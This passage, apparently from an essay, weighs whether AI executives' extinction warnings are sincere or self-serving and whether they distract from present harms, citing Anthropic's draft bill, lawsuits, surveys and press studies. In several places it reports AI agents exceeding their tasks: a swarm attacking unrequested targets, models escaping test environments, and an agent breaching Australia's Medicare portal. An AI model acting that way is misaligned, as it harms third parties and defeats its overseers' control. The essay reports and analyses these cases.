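In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He had criticized doomerism himself in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 with language that recalled religion or science fiction. By September he was calling for the industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

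Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more critical, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Amodei's own essay supports Karpf's point, since it promises that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead. Judged by what the company stands to lose, a call for everyone to slow down is weaker evidence from the leader than it would be from the company in third place.

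Karpf also asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms were that the companies would press ahead, "project optimism" and police themselves.

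The best evidence of attempted regulatory capture appeared on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and was passing around Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1bn of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay the evaluators. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

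Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft had better provisions on security and on models escaping control. But it set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required the court to weigh the harm to a developer of blocking its model, but not the harm of leaving the model alone.

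A company writing the law that will govern it, on terms that make the company hard to stop, is close to a textbook case, but it differs from the case Galloway described. Anthropic's draft required no licences, even for auditors, and protected the company more from the government than from its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

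The company's clash with the Pentagon earlier in the year was a reason for that fear. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted and conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He did not promise to revise it until after the leak.

### Two lists

After criticizing the bill, Calvin listed things Anthropic had done that are hard to reconcile with its warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. The exchange is the closest thing there is to a direct test of whether the warnings disadvantage the company in any way.

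Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of the company's safety policy that dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic had also told Congress that cases of Claude hacking strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim. Amodei answered that Anthropic had backed SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, built strict filters against biological weapons, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies and fought with the Pentagon. He called the spending ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better.

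Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks that in several cases the company had to act for other reasons. That matters for the calculation above, because a delay that a company would have made anyway, for commercial or legal reasons, is weak evidence of what it believes. Even so, it is hard to read the whole list as marketing. A firm that only wanted to sound worried could have done so without turning away Chinese customers or starting a dispute with the Pentagon. More plausibly, Anthropic's leaders believe a good part of what they say, and give way to commercial pressure more often than people with their stated beliefs should.

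### The warnings come back

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a court to bar the companies from developing more advanced models, arguing that this is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. Their evidence includes statements by Amodei, Musk and other leaders about AI destroying civilisation, and models that escaped test environments and attacked government websites.

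The lawsuit is evidence against the idea that doom talk shifts blame. The plaintiffs quote the executives to hold them responsible, and complain that no other industry is allowed to treat products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. An executive who has publicly said that his product might end civilisation will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The case may fail, and the warnings may have been good for business in the meantime, but a lawyer concerned only with the company's interests would have told its chief executive not to give them.

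Other plaintiffs have asked for similar orders. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to stop the company developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said afterwards that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Such a costly step would normally be evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker evidence here because Florida had already asked the judge to intervene.

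The Center for AI Safety, which had gathered the executives' signatures in 2023, organised a second statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories listed in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) rarely agree about AI. They include the physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, also signed.

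Soares's signature shows that a person can now fully believe the warning of extinction and still accuse AI companies of self-interest. In 2023 the accusation came mostly from people who thought extinction was a fantasy, and they used it to explain why anyone would talk about extinction. In the newer version, Anthropic is right about the danger and makes money from being right, and its profits pay for more of what it warns about. This is a stronger accusation than Galloway's because it doesn't require the executives to be lying.

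Amodei's defence is that somebody will build the technology, that authoritarian states must not be first, and that a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better practice. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set an example from second place, and that the example is not good enough if the problem is as hard as he thinks it is. Other critics point to the companies' conduct. D'Ancona (2026) argues in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* that a trillion-dollar share sale brings closer the apocalypse that Anthropic makes "pious claims" about averting. None of the companies in the lawsuit has stopped building AI or raising money for it. This doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere, because his theory and his interests both give him reason to keep building and raising money.

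A law that slowed Anthropic down while it was ahead would test whether its warnings are sincere or self-serving. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for such a law, with audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also said that states should stay free to go further in most areas, six weeks after the leak of a draft that would have stopped them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) correctly described this as a chief executive asking once more for his own rules to bind all his competitors. The rules would bind Anthropic too, but asking for them will do the company very little harm until Congress writes the bill and Anthropic's lobbyists have to take a position on the speed limit.

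## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Warnings of extinction could do damage even if every executive who gave them were sincere, because they could use up attention that other problems need. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial of June 2023, is the best-known statement of this charge. It called the doomsday talk "a magician's sleight of hand". It argued that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk without other communities. Galloway was arguing at about the same time that fear invites regulation, which conflicts with the editorial's claim that doom talk weakens the case for it.

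The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a broader case in *AI Risks* (2023), published in the *New York Times* and later on the blog Schneier on Security. They divided the people warning about AI into doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who talk about national security, and mostly sided with the reformers. They cited harms such as biased policing, software that marks down CVs with feminine wording, and the traumatic, badly paid work of OpenAI's contractors in Kenya, which Naughton had also raised. They worried that apocalyptic predictions would stifle the push for rules to address such harms, but also wrote that society can surely deal with several problems at once. If that is right, talk of extinction need not distract people from present harms, and whether it does is an empirical question.

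*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion, and finds a gap at each causal step. For example, investment in AI and talk of extinction rose together, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the talk did bring in investment, that wouldn't show that the investment led people to neglect present harms.

The charge also combines three claims that need different evidence: that the public cares less about present harms, that the press covers them less, and that governments do less about them.

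### What people think after reading about extinction

The public is the easiest of the three to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

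The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
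| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, whereas they should be decreases if talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. Only the first, +0.18, is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for testing dozens of hypotheses, a few of which would look positive by chance. In the largest experiment, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

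The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May 2024, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. After correction, the fall just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The June experiment found no such fall, and its results make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But all the June participants were American, while half of the May participants were British. So the one sign of distraction has failed to replicate in the United States, and nobody has retested it in Britain, where Naughton's readers live.

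I would be wary of the paper's title for other reasons too.

Participants read five headlines once and answered the questions in the same sitting, whereas the distraction charge is about years of coverage. They also didn't have to trade one kind of danger off against the other, because a person can rate both nine out of ten. And a survey that asks about bias reminds people of it, whereas people who are distracted from something usually don't think of it until somebody brings it up. The text of the article claims less than its title, reporting no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the study as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

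Surveys outside the laboratory give similar results. The Media Leader's *Public's top concern with AI* reports a representative British poll released as the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety opened in November 2023, after months of headlines about extinction. The leading worries were misinformation (67%), AI's lack of human creativity and judgement (63%) and lost jobs (61%). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract people from present harms.

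### What the press covered

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch and finds that coverage of AI shifted towards a "more cautious and even alarmist stance". The volume of coverage also grew so much that almost any topic connected with AI probably got more space. Extinction could therefore take a larger share of the coverage while bias and surveillance also gained readers.

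Existential risk made up a small share of news coverage of AI harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to sort the harms mentioned in 16,312 articles. Societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Existential risk appeared in 7.2%, or 9.0% in Europe. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in 13% or more, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risk.

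These figures are rough. The team could use only articles that were free to read, and when they checked the model's sorting against their own, they found it had put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. An article that mentions extinction only in its last paragraph counts the same as one with extinction in the headline. Still, the errors would have to be enormous for extinction to dominate the coverage when the measured figure is 7%.

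The critics have a better case on the environment. Only 1.9% of the articles mentioned environmental harm, about a quarter of the share that mentioned extinction. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* had named the water and energy used by data centres among the present harms neglected in talk of "long-term imagined risks". The press did neglect environmental harm, but the study cannot show whether talk of extinction was the reason, since editors may simply have found data centres uninteresting.

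*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, breaks down British coverage by type of risk. It covers 2,114 British articles, 803 of them from the Guardian's website, where the Observer's columns also appeared at the time. Malicious use featured in 38.0% of the 2,114 articles, socioeconomic and environmental harm in 36.8%, discrimination and toxic content in 21.2%, and misinformation in 18.4%. The paper gives no separate figure for extinction, which falls mainly under a heading that also includes ordinary malfunctions and accounted for less than 20% of the articles.

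Headlines may give a different impression from articles. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, studied British headlines from the first five months of 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi cite them for the observation that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. But a search described on a University of Nottingham blog found only about 200 items on AI and existential risk in British newspapers between 2007 and 2023. People who remember the press of 2023 as full of apocalyptic stories are probably remembering its front pages. Reporters were covering discrimination throughout, as the Reuters Institute had found for 2018.

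### What governments did

Experiments and article counts cannot settle whether talk of extinction has distracted officials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

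The Bletchley summit is the critics' main example. Rishi Sunak's government invited ministers and companies to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and concentrated on their misuse and on loss of control. More than 100 trade unions, charities and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak beforehand that the event was a missed opportunity and marginalised the workers and communities that AI affected most, such as people sacked by an algorithm or refused a loan because of their postcode. On the summit's first day Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked in a speech in London whether it was not existential for a pensioner to lose health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

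British spending followed a similar pattern. In April 2023 the government announced £100m for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it gave £10m to existing regulators, who deal with AI in areas such as healthcare and finance, to help them prepare. This difference is better evidence for the distraction charge than anything in the surveys, but it isn't conclusive. The government announced the £100m before the executives' statement on extinction, and the money was also meant to build up British AI. The regulators might not have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

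European Union politicians heard the warnings about extinction and still legislated on present harms as well, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are a distraction. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament voted to add to the list of uses that the AI Act would ban. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the Parliament in September. Negotiators agreed the Act in December, five weeks after Bletchley. It bans social scoring, the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also sets rules for software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and separately requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic risks".

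In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on recruitment and credit by up to 16 months. Its reasons were late technical standards and the burden on business, not concern about extinction.

Other governments also acted on present harms in these years. Britain's Online Safety Act, which made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent, became law six days before the summit. The US Congress passed a law on such images in 2025, and eighteen months later Amodei was still asking it to pass one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models, and President Trump cancelled the whole order in January 2025. In the United States at least, the main obstacle to rules on present harms has been opposition to regulation.

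### Whether the same measures serve both

People who take existential risk seriously often reply that the two causes support each other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan, two AI safety researchers, argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. One possible reason, suggested earlier in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), is that the social and political damage existing systems do may make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose voters cannot agree on what is true will be worse at handling a pandemic.

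The philosopher Huw Price replied to Nature in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), writing that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that ignoring either would be like tying one hand behind their back. His main complaint was that the editors had forgotten a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offered that figure as a very rough ceiling on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. The editors would have needed more certainty than anyone has to dismiss the danger.

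Price's rule is a test of which dangers a government should take seriously. It is a good answer to people who call extinction a fantasy, but it doesn't help a government divide its budget. A harm that is already happening passes the test automatically, so extinction and present harms both stay on the list. Price accepts that time and money are finite and recommends a joined-up approach to avoid wasteful specialisation.

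People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms can cooperate on some measures more than others. A law that made developers liable for damage could cover both a wrongful arrest and a power cut. Both camps would also benefit if developers had to disclose what a model was trained on and how it failed in testing. The testing itself overlaps less. Checking whether a model can help to design a virus doesn't show whether it marks down women's CVs, and the two jobs need different experts. Parliamentary time is even harder to share, because the time a committee spends on one clause is unavailable for another.

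*Red teaming existential risk from AI* presses this counter-reply, questioning whether governments with limited resources should divert energy to risks that nobody can quantify. It adds that forecasts beyond about five years are nearly useless for policy and that the historical rate of human extinction is zero. The point about resources is fair, but the historical rate is weak evidence because nobody could be around to record a rate above zero, and the essay itself calls it only mild comfort. The five-year horizon has also become less reassuring. A reader who commented on Schneier and Sanders's essay in 2023 objected that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years, which made it an ordinary political problem rather than a concern for the far future.

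### The Medicare breach

The dispute assumes that present harms and loss of control are different things. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

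The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described it in a speech to the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal worries in Canberra and delays in the government's own response.

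A large company's product intruded on a public health system, and the company took months to admit it, which is a kind of harm familiar to critics of doom narratives. The case is also familiar to people worried about loss of control, because the agent pursued an ordinary task by means that its makers say they did not intend. Russell had warned in his Reith Lectures of machines that disregard whatever their goal leaves out, and the breach is a small example. Albanese called its direct effects minor. The breach undermines the idea that worrying about loss of control means ignoring the present, though it is not evidence that an agent could kill everyone.

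It also shows how a measure both camps support can fail to cover a case that concerns both. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts loss of control of a model as one only if somebody dies or is injured. The legislators were thinking of catastrophes, and an agent that reads a government's private files falls below their threshold.
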